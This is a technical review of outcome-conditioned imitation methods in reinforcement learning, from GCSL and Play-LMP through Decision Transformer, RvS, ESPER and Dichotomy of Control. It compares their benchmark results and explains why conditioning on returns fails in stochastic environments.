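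This result depends on the environment being deterministic. If an action in such an environment has ever led to the goal in exactly h steps, some sequence of later actions will lead there every time. At each step, the perfect imitator chooses only among actions from which the goal is still reachable in the time left, so it always arrives. The policy can fail only through its own errors, which have at most T chances to occur. In a random environment, an action that succeeds 10% of the time also appears among the successes, as going left did in the left/right problem.

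*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* extends the analysis to repeated rounds. It proves that the rounds converge to optimal policies in finite deterministic environments, and that results are nearly optimal in environments close enough to deterministic, under some further conditions.

### GCSL in practice

The policies in the main experiments did not receive the number of steps remaining, although the theory depends on it. Including the number sped up learning in the spacecraft task but made exploration worse when a robot arm had to push a block. Without the number, roundabout and direct routes count as equally good demonstrations of reaching the same goal. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless found that their policies took fairly direct paths.

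They tested GCSL on five simulated tasks and measured how far from the goal each episode ended. They compared it with PPO and TD3-HER, which combines Hindsight Experience Replay with an improved version of DDPG. GCSL ended much closer to the goal than either when pushing the block and turning a valve with a robotic claw, and slightly closer when landing the spacecraft. PPO was slightly better at opening a door, where exploration is easier. Emmons and colleagues list GCSL's success rates as 83% for pushing, 81% for moving between four rooms, 70% for landing, and 28% each for the valve and the door, so GCSL missed most of its valve goals despite its wide lead on that task.

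GCSL was also less sensitive than TD3-HER to network size and the number of training updates across nine combinations of the two. When both started from 200 expert demonstrations of pushing, GCSL kept improving, while TD3-HER barely improved on the policy it had cloned from them.

### A log gathered with no task in mind

Earlier in 2019, *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues) had applied the same kind of imitation to a fixed log of human play. People remotely controlled a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons, and did whatever they were curious about. The simpler of the paper's two algorithms, Play-GCBC, cuts a random window out of this log, treats its last state as the goal, and trains the policy to reproduce the actions in that window.

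People can reach the same goal in different ways, such as placing, tossing or bouncing a ball into a cup, and a policy that blends these may do none of them properly. *DreamFormer* (2026), a recent paper on robots that follow written instructions, still describes this as a problem in learning from play. Lynch and colleagues addressed it in their second algorithm, Play-LMP, by adding a *latent plan*, a list of numbers that encodes which way the person chose. During training, one network computes the plan from the whole window. A second network receives only the first and last states and learns to predict which plans are likely. The policy receives the current state, the goal and one plan. After training, the second network generates a new plan about once a second, so the policy follows one method at a time.

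With about seven hours of play, a single Play-LMP policy succeeded 85.5% of the time on 18 tasks that nobody had labelled in the log. For comparison, Lynch and colleagues trained 18 separate behaviour-cloning policies, each on 100 expert demonstrations of its own task, and these averaged 70.3%. Just 30 minutes of play was enough for 71.8%, against 90 minutes of demonstrations. (These figures are for models that received the exact positions of the objects instead of images.)

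Play was useful partly because it was varied. In the same recording time, it covered 4.2 times as much of the space of possible interactions as the demonstrations, and 14.4 times as much as random movement. The operators also acted quite competently, opening drawers and pressing buttons on purpose even though they had no assigned task. This makes play a much better source of examples than the random actions that GCSL and upside-down reinforcement learning start with.

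### Weighting the data or collecting more

The 2019 experiments left a disagreement about what made this kind of imitation work. Kumar and colleagues tested their policies on fixed logs of a million steps, gathered by a partially trained policy. RCP-R, which conditions on the return, did about as well as behaviour cloning. Conditioning on the advantage instead, as RCP-A does, gave better results than the log's average. Together with the gains from exponential weights, this suggested that conditioning needs advantages to work well.

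Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, imitated every trajectory with equal weight. GCSL learned much more slowly when they replaced its own trajectories with data from a random policy, and they concluded that repeated collection was crucial. Their second theorem does not require repeated collection, but it assumes near-perfect imitation for every state and goal. A limited log of random actions contains few examples of pushing a block to a distant corner.

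Neither comparison isolates the cause. RCP-A changes the label itself, which is different from weighting the examples. Upside-down reinforcement learning combines new data with a crude form of weighting, because it discards all but the best episodes. Lynch and colleagues used neither weights nor new data and still did well, but their log was full of purposeful behaviour. One explanation for all these results is that the policy needs enough good examples of the outcome it must produce. Repeated data collection can add such examples, and weighting gives the existing ones more influence.

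Eysenbach and colleagues proved in 2022 that repetition can make such policies worse. It was also unnecessary on GCSL's own tasks, where Emmons and colleagues matched GCSL's average success rate in 2021 using only a fixed log of random actions.

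## 2021: Decision Transformer and the RvS study on fixed datasets

Most of the 2019 algorithms gathered new data as they learned, which made it hard to tell how much the labels contributed. Two studies from 2021 used only fixed logs. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, on long stretches of each trajectory. Later that year, Emmons and colleagues got similar scores on the same simulated robots with a small network that takes in only the current state and the label.

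### A trajectory as a sequence of tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Decision Transformer treats a trajectory the same way. Each step becomes three tokens, for the return-to-go R̂, the state s and the action a:

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

Trip 2 of the delivery robot becomes the sequence 9, lift, walk to hall, 10, hall, deliver to office.

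The network converts each token into a list of numbers, using separate conversions for returns, states and actions, adds a code for the time step, and passes the result through *attention* layers. For each token, an attention layer scores how relevant that token and every earlier one are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. A mask hides later tokens so that the network cannot use the action it must predict. Training raises the probability of each logged action or, if actions are continuous, reduces the squared error between the predicted and logged actions. The network could also predict states and returns, but Chen and colleagues found that this did not improve performance.

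The input covers only the last K steps, or 3K tokens. K, the *context length*, was 20 for the walking and running tasks and 30 for most of the video games. To use the trained network, the program repeats three steps:

1. Give the network the recent history, ending with the current target return and the current state.
2. Carry out the action that it outputs.
3. Subtract the reward received from the target, and add the new target and state to the history.

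Suppose the delivery robot starts at the lift and the user asks for a return of 9. Walking to the hall gives a reward of −1, so the target rises from 9 to 10. In the log, a return-to-go of 10 in the hall is paired with delivering to the office, which is the right action. Upside-down reinforcement learning updates its target in the same way, but it also takes a deadline as input and does not use the history.

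### Games, simulated robots and a key

For the Atari games, Chen and colleagues used half a million steps, 1% of a deep Q-network's experience during training. They mainly compared their method with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a value learner that lowers its estimates for actions missing from the log. A score of 0 matches random play, and 100 matches a professional gamer. The cloning column gives scores for the same transformer without the return tokens.

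| Game | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer, K = 1 | Cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 | 138.9 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 13.6 | 17.3 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 85.2 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

Each Decision Transformer score is an average of three training runs, and the Breakout runs varied so much (±97.5) that its lead over CQL on that game is uncertain. The return label made little difference on Qbert and Seaquest, and the history mattered more. With only one step of context, Decision Transformer did worse in all four games than cloning with the full context, even though the cloning network received no return. This is surprising because the current input already includes several recent frames, which should be enough to choose an action. Chen and colleagues suggest that the log mixes many policies, and that the history helps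 the network identify which policy it is imitating.

The walking and running tasks come from D4RL, a public collection of logs for offline reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues used three logs for each of three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. The *medium* log comes from a partly trained policy that scores about a third as much as an expert. The *medium-replay* log holds everything a learning agent experienced on its way to that level. The *medium-expert* log combines equal amounts of medium and expert data. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine logs, CQL 63.9 and plain cloning 46.4.

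Chen and colleagues took the CQL scores in this comparison from an earlier publication. Emmons and colleagues note that those scores came from an older version of the logs, with faults that D4RL later fixed. When they ran CQL on the corrected version, it averaged 80.6 on the same nine logs, about 6 points more than Decision Transformer.

Decision Transformer's advantage was much clearer when rewards came late. Chen and colleagues modified the Hopper logs by moving all of each episode's reward to the last step. On the medium-expert log, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3. Upside-down reinforcement learning had handled late rewards similarly well in 2019.

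In another test, Key-to-Door, an agent can pick up a key in the first room, must cross an empty second room, and earns a reward at a door in the third room only if it has the key. The log contained random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time, so 1,000 trajectories should include about 31 successes. Trained on 1,000 trajectories, Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time and CQL 13.1%. With 10,000, they succeeded 94.6% and 13.3% of the time. Cloning only the successful trajectories worked about as well as Decision Transformer, at 69.9% and 95.1%.

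### Is it just filtered cloning?

Chen and colleagues checked whether Decision Transformer does more than copy the best part of the log. They ranked the data by episode return and used behaviour cloning to train policies on the top 10%, 25%, 40% and 100%. Across eight medium and medium-replay logs, including two for a simulated reaching arm, the average score was 56.7 for cloning the top 10%, 56.1 for Decision Transformer and 39.5 for cloning all the data. The researchers warn that the best percentage can only be found by running the policies, although 10% was the best fixed choice on average.

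Filtering worked badly on Atari. In Pong, cloning the top 10% of the data scored 2.5 and cloning all of it scored 85.2, compared with 106.1 for Decision Transformer. Ten per cent of the Atari log is only 50,000 steps, probably too few for a network that also has to learn to interpret images. Decision Transformer can learn this from the mediocre episodes too, and the return label separates them from the good ones. Keeping all the data seems to help most when data is scarce.

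### The RvS study

By this point, researchers had offered three explanations for why outcome-conditioned imitation sometimes works well. Ghosh and colleagues credited repeated data collection, Kumar and colleagues credited advantages and weighting, and Chen and colleagues credited sequence models. Emmons and colleagues used none of these, training a plain network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each on a fixed log in which every example has equal weight. The network's input is the state with the outcome appended.

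They tested two labels. RvS-G uses a state drawn at random from the rest of the trajectory. RvS-R uses the average reward over the remaining steps:

ω = (r_t + … + r_H) / (H − t + 1)

Here H is the maximum length of an episode. Emmons and colleagues found it important to use this maximum even when an episode ends early. Suppose the limit is 1,000 steps, and from step 501 a walking robot earns 3 per step for 100 steps and then falls. The label at step 501 is 300 / 500 = 0.6, not 3, because the 400 steps after the fall count as zeros.

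Emmons and colleagues ran the method on 26 tasks in four suites. The locomotion suite adds three logs of random actions to the nine described above. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must walk to a target in a maze, and many of the logged walks cover only part of the route. In Kitchen, a robot arm trained on human demonstrations must complete several subtasks, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. The fourth suite is the five goal-reaching tasks from the GCSL study. The table gives average scores, with two figures for CQL where the study lists both published results and its own rerun.

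| Suite | RvS-G | RvS-R | Decision Transformer | Cloning | Filtered cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 53.5 | 25.6 | 19.8 | 16.7 | 41.4 | 50.6 published, 11.4 rerun |
| Kitchen | 54.0 | 1.0 | – | 51.5 | 36.7 | 48.2 published, 18.9 rerun |
| Locomotion, all 12 logs | – | 54.7 | 57.0 | 39.6 | 56.2 | 63.0 rerun |
| Locomotion, 3 random logs | – | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 10.1 rerun |
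| GCSL tasks | 62.0 | – | – | – | – | – |

On locomotion, the small network came within 2.3 points of Decision Transformer, and filtered cloning, which does not condition on anything, averaged between the two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) takes the small network's result as a sign that return conditioning, not the transformer, is the important ingredient. A more cautious conclusion from all three results is that copying the good trajectories was enough on these logs, and that it mattered little whether a filter or a label selected them.

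CQL did better than all three. Emmons, Eysenbach and Levine (2022) attribute the lead of value-based methods to the random logs in *Offline RL made easier*. The gap is proportionally widest on those logs, with CQL scoring 18.6 on the random HalfCheetah log against 3.9 for RvS-R. But CQL also led on the other nine logs, by 80.6 to 71.7, so the random logs don't fully explain its lead.

Random data worked much better for the GCSL tasks. After training on random actions, RvS-G reached an average of 62.0% of its goals, compared with 58.0% for GCSL, which collected new data as it learned. RvS-G's lead came from one task, opening a door, where it succeeded 95.8% of the time and GCSL 28%. GCSL did better on the other four tasks, averaging 65.5% against 53.6%. A log of random actions may be enough for some goals, but this result does not show that collecting more data is generally useless.

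### Goals or returns as labels

The choice of label had a much larger effect than the choice of network. AntMaze has three mazes, with two logs for each. In the smallest maze, RvS-R about matched RvS-G on one log and beat it on the other. Across the four logs from the two larger mazes, RvS-G averaged 48.7, RvS-R 4.9, and Decision Transformer less than 1.

AntMaze only gives a reward at the target, so all failed walks get the same return label. A goal label records where each walk went, so a walk that never reached the target may still show how to reach a nearby corridor. Emmons and colleagues suggest that RvS-G benefits from this because reaching neighbouring places in a maze takes similar behaviour. They call this compositionality in space, in contrast to the Bellman backup, which joins a path from A to B with one from B to C. Return labels provide neither kind of composition, and *Deep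 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists difficulty joining trajectories as Decision Transformer's central limitation.

However, this cannot fully explain RvS-R's low score. Filtered cloning, which copies only the successful walks, averaged 35.4 over the four logs from the larger mazes. If RvS-R had separated successes from failures perfectly, it would have imitated the same walks and scored about the same. It scored 4.9, which suggests that the network made poor use of the label or that the requested value did not match the labels of the successful walks.

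In Kitchen, RvS-R scored 1.0, while plain cloning, which uses no label, scored 51.5. Emmons and colleagues had requested a score of 110, higher than the expert's, and such an unfamiliar request may have disrupted behaviour that the network could otherwise copy. RvS-G, which uses goals as labels, averaged 54.0 across the three Kitchen logs, only slightly better than cloning. It beat cloning on two of them, by 60.3 to 51.5 and by 51.4 to 38.0, but lost by 50.2 to 65.0 on the log in which every demonstration completes all the subtasks.

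A goal has to describe the task well. Emmons and colleagues also tried goals for running and walking, using states from near the end of the highest-return or longest trajectories. They tested 200 such goals in the simulator and kept the best, but the policy still did not match RvS-R. A single state of a running robot does not specify how far it should run. In Kitchen, commanding a state with all the subtasks complete worked well, as did commanding one subtask at a time and adding the next after each success. Most commands for a single subtask did worse, but commanding only an open microwave worked surprisingly well, perhaps because that subtask was the most common in the demonstrations.

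The AntMaze comparison also gives RvS-G information that the other methods lack. The user supplies the target's coordinates, whereas CQL has to infer its location from rewards. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinates are prior knowledge about the task. Because the coordinates leave out the angles of the robot's legs, they also avoid the overly strict goals that later made full-state relabelling difficult. The comparison is less favourable to RvS among methods that use only rewards, where RvS-R scores 25.6 and the published version of CQL scores 50.6.

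The two CQL figures come from different versions of the AntMaze logs. The published AntMaze scores use an older version, which marks the ends of some episodes incorrectly. Emmons and colleagues kept these scores because their early experiments suggested that value learners were fairly robust to such errors. When they reran CQL on the newer version with the CQL researchers' code and settings, it scored only 11.4. RvS-G beat the published CQL score narrowly and the rerun by 42 points. The published score is the safer comparison, since it shows what CQL could achieve with good tuning.

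### Network size, dropout and validation loss

The best networks were generally larger than the ones researchers normally use for imitation or reinforcement learning. An outcome-conditioned policy has to learn a different distribution of actions for each label in each state, including labels for bad outcomes that nobody will request, whereas a cloned policy learns only one per state. Wider networks scored higher most clearly on one Hopper log and one Kitchen log.

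This may explain why Kumar and colleagues needed weights in 2019. Emmons and colleagues conjecture that weighting good examples more heavily helps a small network fit them, and that a larger network can manage without the weights. They found a similar effect in the GCSL tasks when they changed the form of the output. A network that assigned a separate probability to each discrete action did at least as well as one that output a single bell curve, which cannot represent two distinct good actions without also favouring the actions in between.

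Emmons and colleagues also tested *dropout*, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step to discourage memorisation. Switching off 10% of units usually helped on the small Kitchen log of complete human demonstrations. It made no difference on the block-pushing task and lowered scores on the medium-expert Hopper log and in a medium-sized maze. The maze result surprised them, because few of the logged walks there succeed and they had expected the network to overfit.

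Emmons and colleagues trained on 80% of each Kitchen log and found that the *validation loss*, the prediction error on the held-out data, was only loosely related to the policy's return. Three combinations of network size and dropout rate had almost the same validation loss, yet their returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4. Returns also kept rising after the loss had mostly stopped falling. Supervised learning, which includes outcome-conditioned imitation, ordinarily uses validation loss to choose the size and dropout rate. If that worked here, it would avoid having to test a robot with dozens of candidate policies.

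One likely reason is that the loss averages over all the labels in the log, while the score depends only on the actions for the label the user requests. A network could improve its predictions for the many mediocre outcomes without improving them for the rare good ones. Emmons and colleagues recommend widening the network until the score stops improving and then trying a little dropout, which requires access to the environment to measure the score.

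### Asking for 100 and getting 70

Emmons and colleagues tested whether RvS-R could achieve whatever return the user requested. They used the medium-expert Walker log, where almost all trajectories come from either a mediocre policy or an expert. The policy scored about 70 when they requested 100, and about 105 when they requested 110. Across the whole range of requests, it produced only these two kinds of behaviour.

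This resembles filtered cloning without an explicit filter, since the requested return determines which half of the log the policy copies. The training data contains few examples with intermediate returns, so the network has to extrapolate, and the examples it treats as most similar may belong to either half. You can't tell from the number alone that a request for 100 falls on the wrong side, because 100 is the expert's score.

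Chen and colleagues had reported much better control. On the medium-replay logs for HalfCheetah and Walker, and in Pong, Decision Transformer achieved almost exactly the requested return, and in Seaquest it could exceed the best return in the log. Medium-replay logs record an agent's gradual progress, so they should contain many intermediate returns. This probably explains much of the difference, although the networks also differed.

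Because a small change in the target return can matter so much, both groups chose it separately for different tasks. Emmons and colleagues set the RvS-R target to 110 on the medium-expert logs, 60 on the medium Hopper log and 40 on the medium HalfCheetah log. Chen and colleagues used expert-level returns for Hopper and Walker, half of that for HalfCheetah, and about five times the best return in the log for Qbert and Seaquest. Emmons and colleagues tuned their targets by running the policy, which an offline learner cannot do, and they list choosing a target without such tests as an open problem. Their RvS-R scores therefore show how well the policy performs once a good target has been found. Filtered cloning had no target to tune, which makes its similar locomotion score more impressive.

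### Later doubts about the transformer

Later experiments mostly confirmed that the transformer was not essential for simulated robots. *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?* (Siebenborn, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one element at a time. Both models were trained on expert data to keep a simulated rotating pendulum upright. The expert's average return was 5.95, compared with 5.93 for the LSTM, 1.82 for plain cloning and 0.46 for Decision Transformer. On the physical pendulum, the LSTM and plain cloning matched the expert, while Decision Transformer again failed. The transformer ran with its default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

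Another replacement, *Decision ConvFormer* (2023), uses filters that combine only neighbouring steps. In a comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, 2026), it scored 93.0, 110.4 and 109.6 on the three medium-expert logs, against 86.8, 107.6 and 108.1 for Decision Transformer. Recent steps seem to provide most of the useful history for tasks like these.

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, 2023) compared Decision Transformer, CQL and plain cloning across more kinds of data. On the nine locomotion logs with ordinary rewards, CQL averaged 83.6 and Decision Transformer 77.5. When the whole reward came at the end of the episode, CQL fell to 40.8, while Decision Transformer barely changed, at 76.6. Decision Transformer also did best on two robot-arm tasks with logs from partly trained agents,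 succeeding 89.6% of the time, against 57.2% for cloning and 35.2% for CQL. But cloning did best on all the unaltered human demonstrations. With logs from skilled operators, it succeeded 91.3% of the time, against 83.1% for Decision Transformer and 45.6% for CQL. This fits the Kitchen results, where cloning was already hard to beat.

The amount of data also mattered more than the size of the network in these experiments. On Atari, five times as much data raised Decision Transformer's average score by a factor of 2.5, while extra layers alone did not raise it and may have lowered it. Adding low-return trajectories to the locomotion data sometimes hurt CQL's performance but never Decision Transformer's.

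Bhargava and colleagues concluded that Decision Transformer was the best of the three methods when rewards are sparse, but they had not included filtered cloning. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) added it to the same delayed-reward tests in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, using a small network and the top 10% of trajectories. It averaged 78.2 on the nine locomotion logs, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer, and was ahead on seven of them. The 2.8-point difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so the two methods are better described as equal in performance. Filtered cloning had about half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time.

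Omori and colleagues explain that when the reward comes only at the end, the label does little more than mark which trajectories are good. But when they trained Decision Transformer only on the top 10%, its average fell to 72.9, so it had apparently learned something from the rest. Their conclusion also covers only robots whose positions and speeds are available as numbers. None of these studies showed that filtering works on Atari images with little data, where Chen and colleagues had found it weakest.

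In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the transformer but handle the return differently. They point out that successive returns-to-go differ only by the reward received between them. If the states and actions already contain everything relevant about the past, only the latest return-to-go adds information. Their network processes states and actions alone, then uses the latest return to scale and shift the signal from which it predicts the action. This cut the sequence from 3K to 2K tokens and improved scores on the locomotion logs. Hiding the older returns from the original transformer helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from how the return enters the network. Similarly, Srivastava and colleagues found in 2019 that a command worked more reliably when it multiplied the network's signals than when it was appended to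 the state.

In their second paper, the same researchers acknowledge that earlier returns are useful when a sudden reward reveals an event that the state does not show. For harder tasks with a robotic hand, they generally got their best results from a design that combines the whole series of recent returns with the states.

### Choosing a target and making the policy follow it

Piché, Pardiñas and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Offline Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning*, let the model choose the request. In one of their two versions, a separate network predicts how likely each return G is from the current state, and the program selects the one that maximises

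p(G | s) · exp(G / η)

where a smaller η makes the request more ambitious. Suppose the network predicts returns of 60, 80 and 100 with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%. With η = 20 the program requests 80, and with η = 5 it requests 100. It never requests 120, because that return has a probability of zero. This is the same exponential that Kumar and colleagues used to shift their requests upwards, but here the request depends on the current state. Somebody still has to choose η, and Piché and colleagues tuned it on the tasks, although they also report results with one value for all of them.

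Choosing the requested return well helps little if the policy does not respond to it. In the pendulum experiments, changing the requested return had no visible effect on the achieved return, for either the transformer or the LSTM. In the expert log for one of these tasks, every episode has a return of exactly 1,000, so the network could not learn what a different return would mean. Poor control also occurs with more varied logs. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several descendants of Decision Transformer and found large gaps between requested and achieved returns. There was almost no response to the request on HalfCheetah, one of the tasks on which Chen and colleagues had reported nearly perfect control.

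Yang and Zhang add a penalty during training. Their method changes the requested return by a random amount δ and compares the actions the policy proposes before and after the change, using a learned estimate Q of each action's value. If the request and the value move in opposite directions, the penalty equals the size of the difference in value; otherwise there is no penalty. The method only uses the order of the two values, which makes it less sensitive to errors in their size. It improved both scores and control on the D4RL logs, and a policy trained for HalfCheetah could run at different requested speeds when only the return target changed. But the method has to learn Q with Bellman backups alongside the policy, so it gives up much of the simplicity that Emmons and colleagues sought.

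## 2022: outcomes that were due to luck

The 2021 tests of Decision Transformer and RvS mostly used simulated robots and video games that involve little or no chance. In a card game or a conversation, a good result may be due more to luck than to the actions before it. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that a policy conditioned on returns fails in such cases, and that neither a larger network nor more data can fix this.

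### A gamble that pays 1 half the time

The first example is a single choice among three actions, each equally common in the log. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall, so it must average −6 the other half. The other gamble has an even lower average and never pays exactly 1.

Suppose the log holds 100 attempts at each action and the user requests a return of 1. The safe action accounts for 100 of the matching attempts and the first gamble for 50. A perfect imitator therefore gambles a third of the time, and its expected return is

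1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

A log of three million attempts would give the same answer, even though comparing the average return of each of the three actions is enough to show that the safe one is best.

The gamble paid off in all 50 of the attempts labelled with a return of 1. The 50 losing attempts have different labels, so the examples for a return of 1 look as if they came from an environment where this gamble cannot lose. Russo points out that trajectories selected for success contain both good actions and lucky responses from the environment, and that a policy can copy only the actions. Hindsight Experience Replay overvalued the dangerous square for much the same reason.

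A request for 1 at least improves on this log's average, but other requests can make results worse. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while another always gives 10. A log that contains both equally often averages 5.5. Only the first action ever yields 100, so a policy asked for 100 always chooses it and averages 1.

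This is consistent with Russo's proof that exact conditioning on success never does worse than the behaviour policy. Russo assumes that success is the real objective, but here the objective is a high average return and success is defined as a return of 100. Russo also describes how to label returns so that the guarantee applies, by scaling them to lie between 0 and 1 and marking each trajectory as a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. In this example, a return of 100 always counts as a success and a return of 10 counts 10% of the time. The first action then succeeds 1% of the time and the second 10%, so the conditioned policy picks the second in 91% of cases and averages about 9.2.

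Asking for a return above some threshold can beat these random labels, up to a point. Russo compares the gain in a given state under the two kinds of label:

gain with threshold / gain with random labels = √(Ĩ / I) × correlation

Here I is Russo's ratio, which measures how much success rates vary across the logged actions, and Ĩ is the same ratio with success defined by the threshold. The correlation is between the actions' true advantages and their advantages under the threshold. So a threshold helps if it separates the actions more sharply and still ranks them roughly correctly.

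Russo's illustration has 100 actions. Ninety-nine average 0.5, with results usually near 0 or near 1, and one reliably returns about 0.9. A moderately high threshold works very well because the reliable action nearly always exceeds it and the others often don't. If the threshold is too high, mostly the erratic actions exceed it, and the policy does worse than the log. This is another reason the choice of target return matters so much, and why it is risky to request the best return ever recorded.

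### Which outcomes a policy can deliver reliably

Paster and colleagues call an outcome *consistently achievable* if the policy produces it every time it receives the request. Their theorem concerns a perfect imitator that remembers the whole trajectory so far. For an outcome ω that occurs in the log, they state that the policy can achieve it consistently if and only if

P(s′ | h, a, ω) = P(s′ | h, a)

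where h is the history up to the current state, a is the next action and s′ is the state that follows. In words, knowing how the trajectory ended must not help anyone predict how the environment will respond. The first gamble fails this test. It pays off half the time in the whole log, but every time among trajectories with a return of 1.

The "if" half has a short proof. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. The imitator copies the action probabilities from the logged trajectories that ended in ω. If the responses also have the same probabilities whether or not we condition on ω, the new trajectories have the same distribution as those logged ones, so they also end in ω.

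The "only if" half is too strict. Suppose a lift stops at random on one of two floors, and people in the log press the correct button half the time on the first floor and a tenth of the time on the second. Five out of six successful trips went through the first floor, so the outcome helps to predict where the lift stopped. But a policy conditioned on success presses the correct button on both floors and always succeeds. It is only necessary that chance never makes the outcome impossible.

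In a deterministic environment, every outcome passes the test because the action determines the environment's response. In a random environment, the usual labels, including both final states and returns, often fail it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in the same year, with an error bound that grows as the environment becomes less deterministic.

Paster and colleagues originally stated the theorem for policies that see only the current state. Yang and colleagues found a counterexample with two yes-or-no choices in a row, in which one label covers the trajectories yes–yes and no–no. A policy that remembers its first choice can repeat it. A policy without memory chooses at random both times, so it produces yes–no or no–yes half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem, but report that policies without memory work well in practice.

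### ESPER: replacing the return with an average

Their method, ESPER (environment-stochasticity-independent representations), changes the label so that it passes the test. The method has three phases.

1. **Cluster the trajectories.** A network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. A second network uses the cluster to predict the logged actions, and a third uses it to predict the next states. Training rewards the clustering network for helping the action predictor and penalises it for helping the state predictor.
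2. **Average the returns.** Another network learns the average return of the trajectories in each cluster.
3. **Imitate.** The policy learns to predict the logged action from the state and this average.

The first phase is *adversarial*, because the clustering network and the state predictor have opposing aims. For each step, the clustering network minimises

−β₁ log p(a | s, cluster) + β₂ log p(s′ | history, a, cluster)

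while the state predictor tries to make the second probability as high as possible. The weights β₁ and β₂ set the balance. Without the first term, the network could put every trajectory in the same cluster, which would reveal nothing about luck but nothing about behaviour either.

In the gambling example, the ideal clusters are the three actions. Every attempt at the first gamble then gets the label −2.5, even if it returned 1. Only the safe action is labelled 1, so a policy asked for a return of 1 always chooses it.

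Paster and colleagues also built two harder tests. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of failing to block in the rightmost column. Half of the log comes from a near-perfect player and half from one that always plays in that column, relying on the opponent failing to block. The reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random and the player gets a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile. The log mixes games from a trained player and a random one. The table gives each method's best average return, with the target tuned for the two methods that need one.

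| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four score for Decision Transformer is doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Paster and colleagues say that return conditioning never averaged more than 0.2 on this game, and a plain network conditioned on returns scored 0.24. If those figures are right, CQL did much better than Decision Transformer. ESPER leads in either case. Its scores were almost the same with a plain network as with a transformer.

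In the game 2048, the return-conditioned policy did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5% of them, as the theory predicts. ESPER followed its targets more closely with more data, and users could set its success rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%. In the gambling task, Paster and colleagues trained many versions of ESPER with different settings, and those whose clusters helped predict the environment's responses earned less.

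In a deterministic environment, each trajectory can have its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. On the nine D4RL locomotion logs it averaged 64.2, against 62.7 for Decision Transformer in the same experiments, so protection against luck did not lower the average score there. However, ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings. The same log can also yield different clusters in different runs. Paster and colleagues did not test ESPER with goals as labels, and it isn't obvious what an average of several camera images would mean as a goal.

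### Dichotomy of Control: a label without luck

Yang and colleagues raise two further objections to ESPER. Its adversarial step removes information about random next states but not about random rewards. ESPER also gives the same label to two clusters with the same average return, even if they contain very different behaviour, so the policy may blend them. For example, if driving left or right around an obstacle takes equally long, a policy that blends the two could hit it.

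Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions the policy on a list of numbers z instead of a return. An encoder network computes z from the future part of the trajectory, and the policy learns to predict the logged actions from the history and z. Training is subject to two constraints at every step:

MI(r; z | h, a) = 0 and MI(s′; z | h, a) = 0

MI is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The constraints allow z to contain information about which actions come next, but no information about the reward r or the next state s′ beyond what can be predicted from the history h and the action a.

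The program cannot enforce this exactly, so it penalises the encoder instead. Another network is given z and trained to distinguish the real reward and next state from randomly drawn ones. The more z helps this network, the more the encoder is penalised.

Because z has no obvious meaning to a person, two more networks help choose its value after training. One learns which values of z are plausible from the starting state, and the other learns V(z), the average return of the logged trajectories with that z. The program draws many candidates from the first network, picks the one with the highest V(z) and gives it to the policy.

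Yang and colleagues prove that V(z) then equals the policy's true average return if the constraints hold, training is perfect and the log reflects the real environment. This guarantee is weaker than Paster and colleagues' consistent achievability, because only the average has to match. The result also holds for policies without memory if the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

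The two repairs replace one label with several learned components:

| | ESPER | Dichotomy of Control |
|---|---|---|
| Label | average return of a cluster | numbers that encode future behaviour |
| Luck removed from the label | next states | next states and rewards |
| Networks besides the policy | clustering, action predictor, state predictor, average return | encoder, transition scorer, plausible labels, average return |
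| Request after training | a target chosen by the user | the sampled label with the highest predicted return |

Both methods therefore estimate an average return, which is a kind of value function, but they fit it directly to recorded returns, without Bellman backups. They also have to learn something about the environment's randomness. This departs considerably from the original method of relabelling and imitating. Neither method was designed to combine parts of different trajectories, and Yang and colleagues list this among the problems they leave unsolved.

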